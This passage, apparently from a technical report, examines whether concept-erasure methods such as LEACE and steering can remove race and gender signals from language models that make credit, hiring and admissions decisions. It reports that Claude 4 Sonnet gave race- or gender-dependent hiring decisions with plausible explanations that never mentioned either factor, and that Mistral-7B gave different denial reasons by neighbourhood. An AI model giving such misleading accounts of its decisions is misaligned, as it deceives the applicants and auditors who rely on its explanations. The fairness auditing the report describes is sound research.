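A two-number example shows how LEACE differs from plain projection. Suppose the first number is a race signal of +1 or −1 plus an income signal unrelated to race, and the second is the income signal alone. An applicant with a race signal of 1 and an income signal of 3 has the representation (4, 3). The group averages differ only in the first number, so plain projection deletes that number and leaves (0, 3). LEACE uses the second number to separate income from race in the first, removes only the race signal, and leaves (3, 3). Both results satisfy the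 theorem, but LEACE keeps the income signal in the first number, where a later layer may rely on it.

Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B and measured how well it still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an earlier method called SAL, although both satisfy the theorem. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An analyst who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depended on parts of speech. A lender that uses suppression as a test could make the same mistake, because a credit score may change when the method damages other information.

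A reviewer can use the theorem to sort the methods:

| Method | Are the group averages equal afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Projecting out the difference between averages | Yes |
| Replacing that component with a constant | Yes |
| Projecting out one probe's weights | Usually not |
| INLP | Only once no linear classifier can beat a constant |
| LEACE | Yes |
| Resetting a sparse-autoencoder unit | Usually not |

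A small change to a method can move it out of the "yes" rows. Karvonen and Marks divided each number in the difference between averages by its standard deviation and used the result as their direction. If the standard deviations in the three-number example were 1, 1 and 2, the difference (3, 0, 4) would become (3, 0, 2). Removing that direction would leave a third of the original gap between the averages. The method may still work well in practice, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

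### Equal averages can hide a perfect signal

The theorem covers only linear predictors, so a nonlinear predictor may still be able to identify an applicant's group. Suppose each applicant is represented by a single number. Half of all applicants belong to group A, where the number is −1 or +1 with equal chance, and half belong to group B, where it is always 0. Both groups average 0, so the representation is linearly guarded. But the square of the number is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B, so a predictor that squares it can identify every applicant's group.

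An analyst can also use a simple threshold, assigning every applicant above 0.5 to group A and everyone else to group B. This is right for about half of group A and all of group B, or 75% of applicants, although the rule uses the number only linearly. This does not contradict the theorem, because counting correct answers is not a convex loss. A convex loss also depends on how large each error is. Suppose the analyst predicts 0.5 + 0.3x, where x is the applicant's number and the correct answer is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. For group A, the squared error is 0.04 when x is +1 and 0.64 when x is −1, an average of 0.34. For group B, it is 0.25. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives 0.25 in both groups, which is better overall.

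The gap in the guarantee matters to lenders because they make decisions with thresholds. If the number in the example were a risk score and the lender denied everyone above 0.5, it would deny half of group A and nobody in group B, even though the groups' average scores would be identical.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved a result that does cover yes-or-no decisions. It requires a stricter test of how often the best linear classifier guesses the group correctly when both groups count equally. If that classifier is right at most 51% of the time, any rule that applies a cutoff to a linear score will give the two groups rates of yes decisions that differ by at most 2 percentage points. In general, the limit is twice the classifier's advantage over 50%. In the example above, the advantage is 25 points, so the limit is 50 points,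 and the gap reaches that limit at the cutoff of 0.5.

The limit does not apply to a model that chooses among many answers. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example in which one group's points lie in the top right and bottom left quarters of a graph, and the other group's points lie in the other two. No straight line separates the groups, but a linear classifier with four possible answers can identify a point's quarter and therefore its group. They also used another linear method to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Classifiers with four to eight possible answers could still reveal gender almost perfectly. The researchers had trained these classifiers to reveal gender, and an ordinary classifier might reveal much less.

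For the hypothetical lender, the design of the output therefore matters. A small component that turns the last representation into a risk score can be linear, in which case the limit on decisions can apply. If the model instead writes out "62", it is choosing among thousands of tokens.

### The cost to income and other legitimate information

In the two-number example, LEACE could separate race from income because the representation also contained a clean income signal. Often the two directions overlap. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the amount of one direction that is lost when plain projection removes the other. If both directions have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ, projecting out one leaves the other with a squared length of 1 − ρ².

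Suppose the race and income directions have a cosine of 0.6. Removing the race direction takes away 0.6², or 36%, of the income direction's squared length, which reduces its length from 1 to 0.8. If a later layer still measures income along the original direction, a 10-unit rise in income reaches it as a rise of only 6.4 units, less than the 8 units that the remaining length suggests.

An engineer can keep the whole income direction by subtracting at an angle, as LEACE often does. Samanta and colleagues proved that any linear method that does this must amplify some other direction by at least 1 ÷ √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the removed direction and the income direction. That factor is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and about 3.2 when ρ is 0.95. If the two directions are exactly parallel or opposite, no linear method can remove one and keep the other.

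Another conflict arises when the groups default at different rates. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B will default, and a linear risk score averages 70 for people who default and 30 for people who repay, in both groups. The average score is then 38 for group A and 34 for group B. If the lender applies LEACE to the last representation before the score, the two averages must be equal. To keep the 40-point difference between people who default and people who repay, the score must fall by 4 points for group A relative to group B. Among applicants who will repay, the average score is then 4 points lower in group A than in group B.

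He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. If a protected attribute is associated with the outcome a model should predict, a linear method that equalizes the overall averages must either remove the linear signal of the outcome or leave a linear signal of the attribute among people with the same outcome. Their variant of LEACE equalizes the averages separately for each outcome. In the credit example, it would allow the 4-point gap that comes from different default rates and remove any further gap between people with the same outcome.

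He and colleagues tested the problem on images, including chest X-rays in which they tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. After applying LEACE, they could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, although a test across all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis. Their variant would be harder to use in lending, because a lender does not know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

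### New applicants and estimated race

The theorem applies to the applications the lender used to calculate the averages. A fully trained linear probe has to fail on those applications, so its failure there doesn't show that it would fail on others. New applicants will have slightly different averages, so some difference will remain. According to He and colleagues, the squared size of that difference grows with the length of the representation and shrinks with the number of applications. For a representation of 4,000 numbers, using 80,000 applications would leave about a tenth of the squared difference that using 8,000 would.

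A lender that estimates race from surnames and addresses equalizes the averages of its estimated groups. If errors in those estimates are unrelated to the rest of the application, the difference between the estimated groups is smaller than the true difference but proportional to it, so removing the estimated difference also removes the true one. But the errors are not random, so part of the true difference could remain even when the averages of the estimated groups match exactly.

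### Why a guarantee at one layer does not cover the whole model

The hypothetical lender removes the race direction at a middle layer, but the many layers that follow are not linear. A common component in such layers keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If one such component receives the number from the earlier example and another receives its negative, their sum is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B. Two components are therefore enough to let a linear predictor use a signal that none could use before.

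Later layers also combine information from different positions in the text. If the engineer changes only the last token's representation, the next layer can still copy information from the unchanged representation of "Spelman". Changing every position prevents this direct copying. However, using one average across all positions, as Karvonen and Marks did, does not equalize the averages at each position. For example, a gap of +2 at one position and −2 at another gives an overall gap of zero.

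Even a perfect result at every position could leave a later layer able to identify the applicant's group. He and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no facts that also applies to positions. Suppose half of each group mentions a church, and the representation at one position records whether the applicant does. The representation at another position records only whether "belongs to group A" and "mentions a church" have the same answer. Neither position alone reveals anything about the group, but a later layer that combines them can identify it every time.

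Belrose and colleagues extended LEACE to every layer in a procedure called concept scrubbing. Changing one layer alters the input to every later layer, so calculations based on the unchanged model no longer apply to those layers. The engineer therefore fits LEACE at the first layer, runs the changed representations through to the second, fits LEACE again, and continues through the last layer. This equalizes the averages at the start of each layer on the fitting data. But within each layer, the model can still recover a nonlinear signal and use it before the next removal.

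A model can also stop outputting a concept but still represent it internally. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks until their output for one of 16 items was almost always zero. Restoring a single number in the last layer raised the average AUC for detecting the item from 0.505, close to chance, to 0.815. These networks were far simpler than a language model, and the researchers had kept the internal representation fixed, so the result shows only that this can happen.

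### Methods that aim to remove everything

A guarantee for the whole model would require statistical independence, meaning that the representations at all positions, taken together, have the same distribution in every group. No later calculation, however complex, could then recover race from them. A score computed only from such representations would also approve the same share of every group at any cutoff, which a reviewer can check. If approval rates based on that score clearly differ, the representations still contain information about race. A lender therefore cannot argue both that it removed every trace of race and that the remaining gap reflects real differences in income, because income itself contains statistical information about race wherever incomes differ between groups.

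*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets an upper limit on how much other information a representation can keep after a concept is fully erased. Under its assumptions, which include a finite number of possible representations, that limit is the information in the representation that the concept does not already provide. If a representation contains 10 bits of information and the group accounts for 1 of them, at most 9 bits can remain. This limit cannot always be reached.

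Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe a method that would remove a concept perfectly under ideal conditions. They train one network to compress the representation into a version independent of the concept, and another to rebuild the original from that version plus the concept. If the independence is complete and the rebuilding is perfect, the compressed version has lost only the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything the engineer wants to keep, which is false for race and income in most lending data. Simai and colleagues found in a simulation that small departures from this assumption did little harm, but they do not claim that training reaches the ideal conditions.

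*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) works toward full removal in stages. It first equalizes the averages with LEACE, then reduces differences in how the numbers vary. The second stage would reduce the difference in the earlier example, where group A's number varies and group B's does not. *MANCE* then repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and adjusts the representations against it, since a new probe can detect what an earlier one missed. The paper reports better results than earlier methods across 13 language models, but these results depend on the probes it used.

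Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, information about the concept could be encrypted, so an engineer might be unable to find it and remove it selectively.

### What a reviewer may infer from the theorem

If the lender's method meets the theorem's condition, a reviewer may conclude that the groups had equal average representations in the fitting data, at the layer and positions the lender changed. Any linear score computed directly from those representations then has the same average in each group. The reviewer can check this by recalculating the averages, without relying on the lender's account of how it found the direction.

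The conclusion is most useful when the lender makes the change at the last layer, just before a linear score. The theorem then covers the average score itself, and the result of Ravfogel and colleagues can give a limit on the gap in decisions. For a change at a middle layer, like the hypothetical lender's, the theorem describes an intermediate step and gives no limit on how much race can affect the score.

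In either case, the theorem concerns averages, but a disparate treatment charge is usually about how the lender treated particular people. After suppression, changing a name could still raise some applicants' scores and lower others' by the same amount. Running matched pairs through the suppressed model could reveal this.

A reviewer also cannot use the theorem to judge decisions the lender made before it introduced suppression, because the theorem holds once an engineer equalizes the averages, whether the model had relied heavily on race or ignored it.

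## Experiments that suppress race or gender in model decisions

Researchers have suppressed race or gender in models making simulated university admissions and hiring decisions, then measured how many decisions changed and how well the models worked afterwards. Lenders cannot predict either from the theorem about average representations. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the same experiment for credit, so lenders have to reason from these other kinds of decisions.

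### Suppressing race in two small models

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, to make yes-or-no admissions and hiring decisions about made-up applicants whose names were the only signal of their race. Admissions profiles listed a university, a name, a grade average, and the number of student clubs and recommendation letters. Hiring profiles listed a job, a name, years of experience, a degree, and the number of referrals.

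The researchers compared the model's answers when the same qualifications appeared under Asian, Black, Latino and white names. They counted yes as 1 and no as 0, took the standard deviation of the four answers, averaged it over all profiles and multiplied by 100. Four identical answers score 0, a three-to-one split scores 43 and an even split scores 50.

Gemma initially admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names, and its bias score was 13.5. Each profile whose answer varied with the name scores 43 or 50, so the name must have changed the answer for more than a quarter of the profiles.

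Nguyen and Tan looked for a subspace, a set of directions that together encode race, rather than a single direction. They ran two applicants through the model and copied the part of one applicant's representation that lay inside the subspace into the other's. If the subspace encodes race, the model should then answer as though only the names had been swapped. They trained the subspace to make this happen as often as possible. On test applicants, copying produced the expected answer up to 85% of the time in Gemma and a little over 70% in LLaMA. Gemma's subspace took up 500 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions, about a quarter.

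The researchers then tried two kinds of suppression, both at one layer and only at the last position in the text. Averaging replaced the part inside the subspace with its average over applicants of all races, while projection deleted that part. The table gives the bias score after each, with the share of all applicants the model accepted in parentheses.

| Model and task | No suppression | Averaging | Projection |
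|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 (55%) | 5.8 (60%) | 2.6 (63%) |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 (64%) | 5.3 (67%) | 0 (0%) |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 (52%) | 9.6 (53%) | 9.5 (40%) |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 (69%) | 37.8 (57%) | 0 (0%) |

Projection worked best in Gemma's admissions decisions, where it cut the bias score by 80.8%, compared with 57.5% for averaging. In hiring, averaging cut Gemma's score by 37.9%, but projection made the model reject everyone. A model that rejects everyone gets a perfect bias score, so the score means little without the acceptance rate.

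Nguyen and Tan also deleted a random subspace of the same size, and Gemma then rejected every applicant in both tasks. Deleting that much of a representation can break a model even if the deleted part has nothing to do with race. A lender should run the same check with a random subspace.

Even the better results would be hard to defend in a compliance review. After averaging, Gemma admitted 63% of applicants with Black names and 58% of those with white names, so a 12-point gap favoring white names had become a 5-point gap favoring Black names. The remaining score of 5.8 means the name still changed the answer for about one profile in eight.

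In LLaMA, averaging cut the admissions score by about a third, but the model went from favoring Asian applicants to favoring white ones. In hiring, averaging widened the gap between white and Asian names, raising the acceptance rate for white names from 50% to 84.5% and lowering the rate for Asian names from 83% to 20%.

In another baseline, the researchers replaced Gemma's whole representation at the last position with an average, and the admissions bias score fell only to 11.9. This also averaged the race part, yet most of the bias remained, probably because later layers could still use the name at earlier positions. Those layers had the same access when the researchers averaged only the race part, so a lower bias score in that experiment does not show that the model could no longer use race.

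The bias may also be specific to these two models. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) ran a version of the admissions task on several larger models and found that acceptance rates mostly differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

### Whether a race subspace works elsewhere

A lender would like to find the race feature once and keep using it when the application form or the loan product changes. Nguyen and Tan tested this kind of reuse by applying the subspace they had found in Gemma's admissions task to three new settings.

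Moving the race subspace to the hiring task reduced bias, but only part of the improvement can be credited to that subspace. Averaging cut the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, and acceptances rose by only 4 points. Deleting a random subspace in the same setting cut the score to 4.0, with a similar rise in acceptances.

The second change affected only the layout, replacing the sentence that described each applicant with bullet points listing the same kinds of facts. With this layout, averaging cut Gemma's overall acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. But a subspace found with bullet points did work on sentences, reducing the bias score from 10.9 to 6.4 and raising acceptances by 2 points.

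In the third setting, the prompt stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name. Averaging reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8 but raised acceptances by 20 points, and averaging the whole representation did about as well. Before averaging, Gemma accepted 57% of Black applicants and 19% of white ones, the reverse of the pattern when it had only names. A lender that tested its model with explicit labels could therefore misjudge which applicants the model accepts more often in practice.

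None of the transfers worked in LLaMA. Using its admissions subspace in the hiring task led the model to accept everyone.

These results make it very hard to meet the last review requirement, that the proof still holds after changes. On this evidence, switching from paragraphs to bullet points could disable the control or ruin the model, yet a lender might treat the switch as cosmetic and never send it for validation.

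### Gaps that appear only with realistic context

Karvonen and Marks had much more success with transfer. They gave each of about 110 real résumés of information technology workers names and pronouns that signaled a Black or white man or woman. A model then decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

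With little other context, the race gap averaged over the four instructions was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. The researchers then added the employer's name, its locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points and favored Black and female candidates. Three closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text barely changed the size of the bias in these models.

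The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either. For example, it recommended a Black woman and rejected a white man with the same résumé, and supported each decision with plausible comments about military experience.

To suppress race and gender, Karvonen and Marks first found directions for both features using a separate set of short, artificial scenarios that covered many kinds of decisions, including credit. They then held both features at a midpoint at every layer and text position. They could do this only in the open-weight models. The table shows the results with Meta's description in the prompt. Race gaps are in percentage points, and both the gaps and the acceptance rates are averages over the four instructions.

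| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Largest race gap after, with a single instruction | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 53.5% → 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 79.6% → 79.3% |

Karvonen and Marks report that suppression kept every gap below 2.5 points, but each of those gaps is also an average over the four instructions, and a lender would use only one prompt. Averaging lets opposite gaps cancel out. After suppression, Gemma-3 12B favored Black candidates by 1.8 points with one instruction and white candidates by 2.7 points with another. The largest remaining gap with a single instruction was 5.4 points, between men and women, also in Gemma-3 12B. Each rate comes from only about 220 applications per group, so many of the remaining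 gaps are differences of only a few applications and could be due to chance.

The anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompt during suppression. The experiment therefore shows what suppression adds to an instruction, not what it achieves alone.

A second test is more relevant to the hypothetical lender's applicant who mentioned Spelman. The researchers removed the names and added one line about an alumni network, naming either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). Two of the models selected candidates from the Black colleges for interviews 7.6 points more often on average. After suppression, the average gaps in the four models ranged from 0.3 to 2.2 points, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction.

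This is the best available evidence that a direction found with one signal of race can reduce the effect of another, but it covers only four colleges and one standard sentence. With one instruction, the gap also reached 4.5 points in favor of graduates of the white universities. The experiment did not test applications that contain several signals that may reinforce one another, such as the applicant's sorority, church and neighborhood.

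The hypothetical lender could not simply cite this result, because the lender removes its race direction at only one middle layer. Karvonen and Marks changed every layer, which gave the model fewer chances to reconstruct race from the remaining information.

### What suppression costs

The two sets of hiring experiments measure the side effects of suppression differently, and neither shows whether the model still makes good decisions. Nguyen and Tan's applicants are imaginary, so their tasks have no correct answers. Karvonen and Marks used real résumés but did not know how the workers later performed. They gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

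These losses are small, but the exam is a poor predictor of how well a model evaluates loan applications. A model could answer chemistry questions as well as before and still become worse at identifying why an applicant missed a payment.

The change in acceptance rates would worry a lender more. Suppression raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate by 13.5 percentage points. For a lender with 40,000 applications a year, the same increase would mean 5,400 more approvals. In another test, which named General Motors as the employer and told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, suppression raised the acceptance rate from 59% to 74%.

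Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the Meta test mainly to the correction of bias. That fits Mistral Small 24B, where suppression closed the gap by lowering the acceptance rate for Black candidates from 46% to 33%, while the rate for white candidates stayed near 33%. The explanation does not fit Gemma-3 12B, which became more lenient overall as well as more even. It accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before suppression, and about 67% of both afterward.

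A lender whose model returns a numerical risk score could raise or lower its cutoff to restore the approval rate it had before suppression. It would then have to check that the score still ranks borrowers correctly, for example by comparing the AUC on past loans with and without suppression.

Methods that remove more of a concept may also remove more of the other information in a representation. Simai and colleagues changed gender in representations from Llama-2-7B, then trained probes to detect the original gender and the person's profession. On unchanged representations, the gender probe was right 78% of the time and the profession probe 56%. Adding a gender direction left profession accuracy the same but raised detection of the original gender to 99%. Their own nonlinear method lowered gender detection to 63% and profession accuracy by 6.7 points.

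### Instructions and text removal as alternatives

A lender should try simpler controls before changing a model's internals, starting with a sentence in the prompt. In the mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues, telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias removed the gap in approvals. Prompting has worked much less well on other models. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma not to discriminate, its bias score in admissions rose from 13.5 to 19.6. When they added that discrimination was illegal and unethical, the score rose to 23.1. Several other instructions made Gemma reject nearly everyone, and most of them made LLaMA accept nearly everyone.

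*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a mortgage study, also found instructions unreliable. The researchers took 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from neighborhoods with large minority populations. They made a second version of each by substituting the figures for a mostly white neighborhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area, leaving the applicant's own finances unchanged. Three of the four models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0% of their counterparts.

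Agarwal and colleagues then told the models that a neighborhood's demographics must not influence the decision. This instruction and two others did not consistently reduce the gaps, and sometimes widened them. The researchers also examined the reasons the models gave for denials. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but it usually gave more reasons for denying the minority-neighborhood version. A lender that checked only approvals would have passed that model, even though applicants from the two kinds of neighborhood would receive different explanations and advice on what to fix.

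The study did not test suppression. A lender would not need it for this signal, because the prompt listed the neighborhood's minority share in a separate field that the lender could leave out.

Removing information from free text takes more work. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested it with 65 short scenarios, including loan applications, that ended in a yes-or-no question. They wrote eight versions of each scenario for different combinations of race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither and used "they". The model's answers to the ninth version showed what it would decide without knowing race or gender, a benchmark that most bias studies lack.

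They measured each answer's distance from this blinded answer in log-odds. The average distance was 1.34 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, enough to turn a 50% chance of a yes into 79%. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it was 3.85, enough to turn 50% into 98%. Telling the models to ignore race and gender increased the distances to 2.49 and 4.64. Asking the models what they would have decided without knowing these facts increased them to 5.46 and 9.24.

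The researchers also placed a redacted version of the scenario below the original in the same conversation and asked the models to consider only the redacted version. The models then showed no significant difference between races or genders. But their answers were 3.81 and 7.25 away from the blinded ones, farther than with no intervention. A model can therefore treat groups alike without deciding as it would if the information were absent.

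The suppression experiments in hiring and admissions measured only whether the model treated groups alike. The rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate suggests that its answers may also have moved away from the answers it would give to blinded applications. A lender could check for this by comparing the scores its model gives with race suppressed to the scores it gives applications from which a person has removed every signal of race.

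Christian and Mazor succeeded by sending only the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model, which therefore could not use the deleted words. When the original model received the copy's answer, it usually adopted it, and no significant differences between groups remained. This method also works with closed models. An examiner can read a redacted application but would need an expert to interpret a race direction.

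The guarantee depends on how completely the redaction removes race and gender. The researchers wrote their scenarios so that both appeared in a few places and were easy to remove. When they told the models to ignore race and gender and let them write the redacted versions, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 78%. Subtler signals in an applicant's own words are much harder to find than pronouns. Redaction can also delete facts the lender needs.

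Redaction is the stronger control when the signal is a separate item, such as a name or a neighborhood figure. Suppression is easier to justify when the signal is part of a relevant sentence, because it leaves the words in place. A lender could use both, redacting the obvious signals and suppressing what is left. Nobody appears to have compared suppression with careful redaction on the same applications, so lenders don't yet know how much suppression would add to redaction.

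### Which group the model favors

The direction of racial bias in language models varies. The mortgage audits found bias against Black applicants and minority neighborhoods, while Karvonen and Marks found bias in favor of Black candidates. A bank examiner, however, usually starts by suspecting that a lender treated a minority group worse.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied the question on a much larger scale in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, testing 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. The 20 models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In past experiments with human employers, Black candidates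 received 32% fewer positive responses than white candidates, and disabled candidates received 41% fewer than others.

The researchers traced much of this to the last stage of training, when developers adapt a model to human instructions and preferences. They compared ten models before and after this stage. It made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. A lender could not avoid the problem by using the earlier versions, because qualifications had almost no effect on those versions' decisions.

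Wang and colleagues found that the final training of Olmo-3-32B, an open model from the research institute AI2, had shifted the internal effects of race and gender in the candidate's favor and the effect of disability against the candidate. A lender that tests only for harm to Black applicants would miss a model that favors them, which is also disparate treatment. To suppress the effect of disability, which matters to mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act, a lender would need a separate direction inside the model. An update to the model's final training could also strengthen, weaken or reverse a bias, even if the developer intended only to make the model more helpful.

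### Credit experiments so far

Two studies from 2026 come closest to the missing credit experiment. Both alter an internal feature to see whether a credit decision changes, but neither evaluates suppression as a control that a lender could leave on. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a mortgage study by Bank of England researchers, steers a model along a race direction.

The other is the audit by Cyberey and colleagues, which includes a credit-scoring task. They converted 1,000 applicant profiles from a German credit dataset into written descriptions and asked four models to classify each applicant as a good or bad risk. They used ordinary sentences that reflect gender stereotypes to find a gender direction in each model. For each applicant, they removed the component along this direction, added back amounts ranging from strongly masculine to strongly feminine, and measured how much the probability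 of a "bad" rating changed.

In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender altered that probability by less than one percentage point, but steering showed an effect of about 5 points against men. If that result is right, a lender's matched-pair test could find no problem even though the model's credit judgments still respond to gender. But steering sets the feature to values the experimenters chose, which real applications may rarely produce. So the result is better evidence that the model can respond to gender than that it treated any of the 1,000 applicants differently.

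In one step of this procedure, the researchers move each applicant to a neutral point, which is a form of suppression. They steer from that point but do not test whether a lender could make sound decisions with applicants at that point. Such a test would require comparing default predictions with and without the change on loans with known outcomes.

### From hiring to lending

Some of the hiring evidence should carry over to lending, because in both settings a model processes a description of a person and returns a short answer. Lenders therefore face a realistic risk that suppression will make a model accept everyone or no one, reverse a gap, or stop working when the prompt changes. The test methods also carry over, including using random subspaces as a baseline and testing with new signals that the engineers did not use to find the direction. The size of the improvement probably does not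 carry over, because it varied too much between two models and two simple tasks for any percentage from these studies to serve as an estimate for a lender's own model.

The experiments were also easier than real lending because the researchers assigned names to profiles themselves. Race therefore had no connection with qualifications, and an ideal control could remove all information about race without affecting information about qualifications. In real loan files, race is associated with income, wealth and past defaults. He and colleagues proved that such associations make an attribute harder to remove, and their image experiments support this. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, the usual overall test became a less reliable measure of what remained after removal as the two attributes became more closely associated. A lender should therefore expect suppression to reduce accuracy more on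 its own files, or leave more information about race in place, than it did with résumés.

Lenders also need finer measurements than employers. The hiring studies counted yes-or-no answers, but a lender may use a score to set an interest rate. A suppression method that closed the gap in acceptances could still leave a difference in price, like the one the applicant's city caused in the audit by Bowen and colleagues. None of the hiring studies would have detected that difference.

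In one respect, lending is a better setting than hiring for testing suppression. A lender knows within a year or two which of its borrowers fell behind, so it can measure how suppression affects the accuracy of its predictions, at least for the kinds of applicants it has approved in the past. An employer rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have performed, and it often has only subjective ratings of the people it hired.

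The suppression experiments covered only race and gender. Signs of other prohibited bases, such as age, can be harder to separate from legitimate information than a name is. An applicant who writes that she lives on a pension reveals something about her age in the same phrase that describes her income, which the lender may consider.

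## Tests for what remains after suppression or apparent fairness

A lender that suppresses a race direction still has to show that race no longer affects the score. Its engineers can run the suppressed model on matched pairs of applications that differ only in signals of race, train new probes to look for remaining race information, or shift the model's representations toward one group and see whether decisions change. These tests can give conflicting results. For example, a model may give the same answer whatever the applicant's name, yet its internal representations may still differ by race in a way that changes decisions when amplified.

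### Equal approvals in a mortgage test

Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England found this combination in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary May 2026 draft that gives their own views, not the Bank's. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. They gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, and forced it to choose between "A" for approve and "B" for deny.

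Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names (p = 0.83). It approved only the white-named version in 12 pairs and only the Black-named version in 10. Its confidence was also similar for both groups at every credit score level.

This is good evidence of equal average treatment, because the margin of error on the gap is only about ±0.6 percentage points. The name still changed 22 decisions, about 5% of the applications that Gemma approved under at least one name. Replacing one white name with another might change as many decisions, so these 22 do not show that race mattered.

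*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. In a loan approval task, the search found that two models favored applicants described as proficient in English, by 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points. This preference could disadvantage applicants because of their national origin.

### The race difference inside the model

Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the average representation of the white-named applications from that of the Black-named ones, at the last position in the text, where the model produces its answer. The length of this difference rose from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as the model amplifying a racial signal, then suppressing it just before answering.

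The race difference grew little relative to the whole representation. It was about 1% as large as a typical applicant's representation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so the rest of the representation must have grown about as much. The drop at the end may have happened because the model rescaled everything rather than removing the race difference, since the paired representations became slightly less aligned in the last layer.

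Some difference is expected because the two versions contain different names. The researchers used steering to test whether it could affect decisions. They took 100 pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 of the applicants with white names and 31 of those with Black names. They multiplied the average race difference by a strength of up to 40 and added the result to each applicant's representation, one layer at a time.

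Pushing the 32 approved white-named applications toward the Black average turned nearly all of them into denials, but only at layers 18 to 24 and at the highest strength. Pushing at early or late layers had little effect. Pushing denied Black-named applications toward the white average rarely turned them into approvals.

The researchers wanted to know why late layers had the largest race difference but did not respond to steering. They took the differences from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24 instead. The difference from layer 46 overturned all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They concluded that the late difference is a strengthened signal that could affect decisions, not just accumulated noise.

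A placebo test repeated the procedure with pairs of two white names or two Black names. The average differences were much smaller, and steering with them overturned far fewer approvals.

Two other open-weight models also approved both groups at similar rates and had growing internal differences, but they responded differently to steering. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best in later layers and changed decisions most for applicants with Black names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering did not reliably change decisions. At the layers that responded, the two permitted answers together had less than half of the total probability, so the model was no longer answering the question coherently. Changes to the instructions or a little extra training could also break the equal treatment.

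### What a push of 40 times can show

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, describes steering as a causal test of a direction found by a probe. If steering along the direction consistently changes the output, the direction probably influences behavior. But this evidence, like that from the gender steering by Cyberey and colleagues, applies only to the representations the researcher created.

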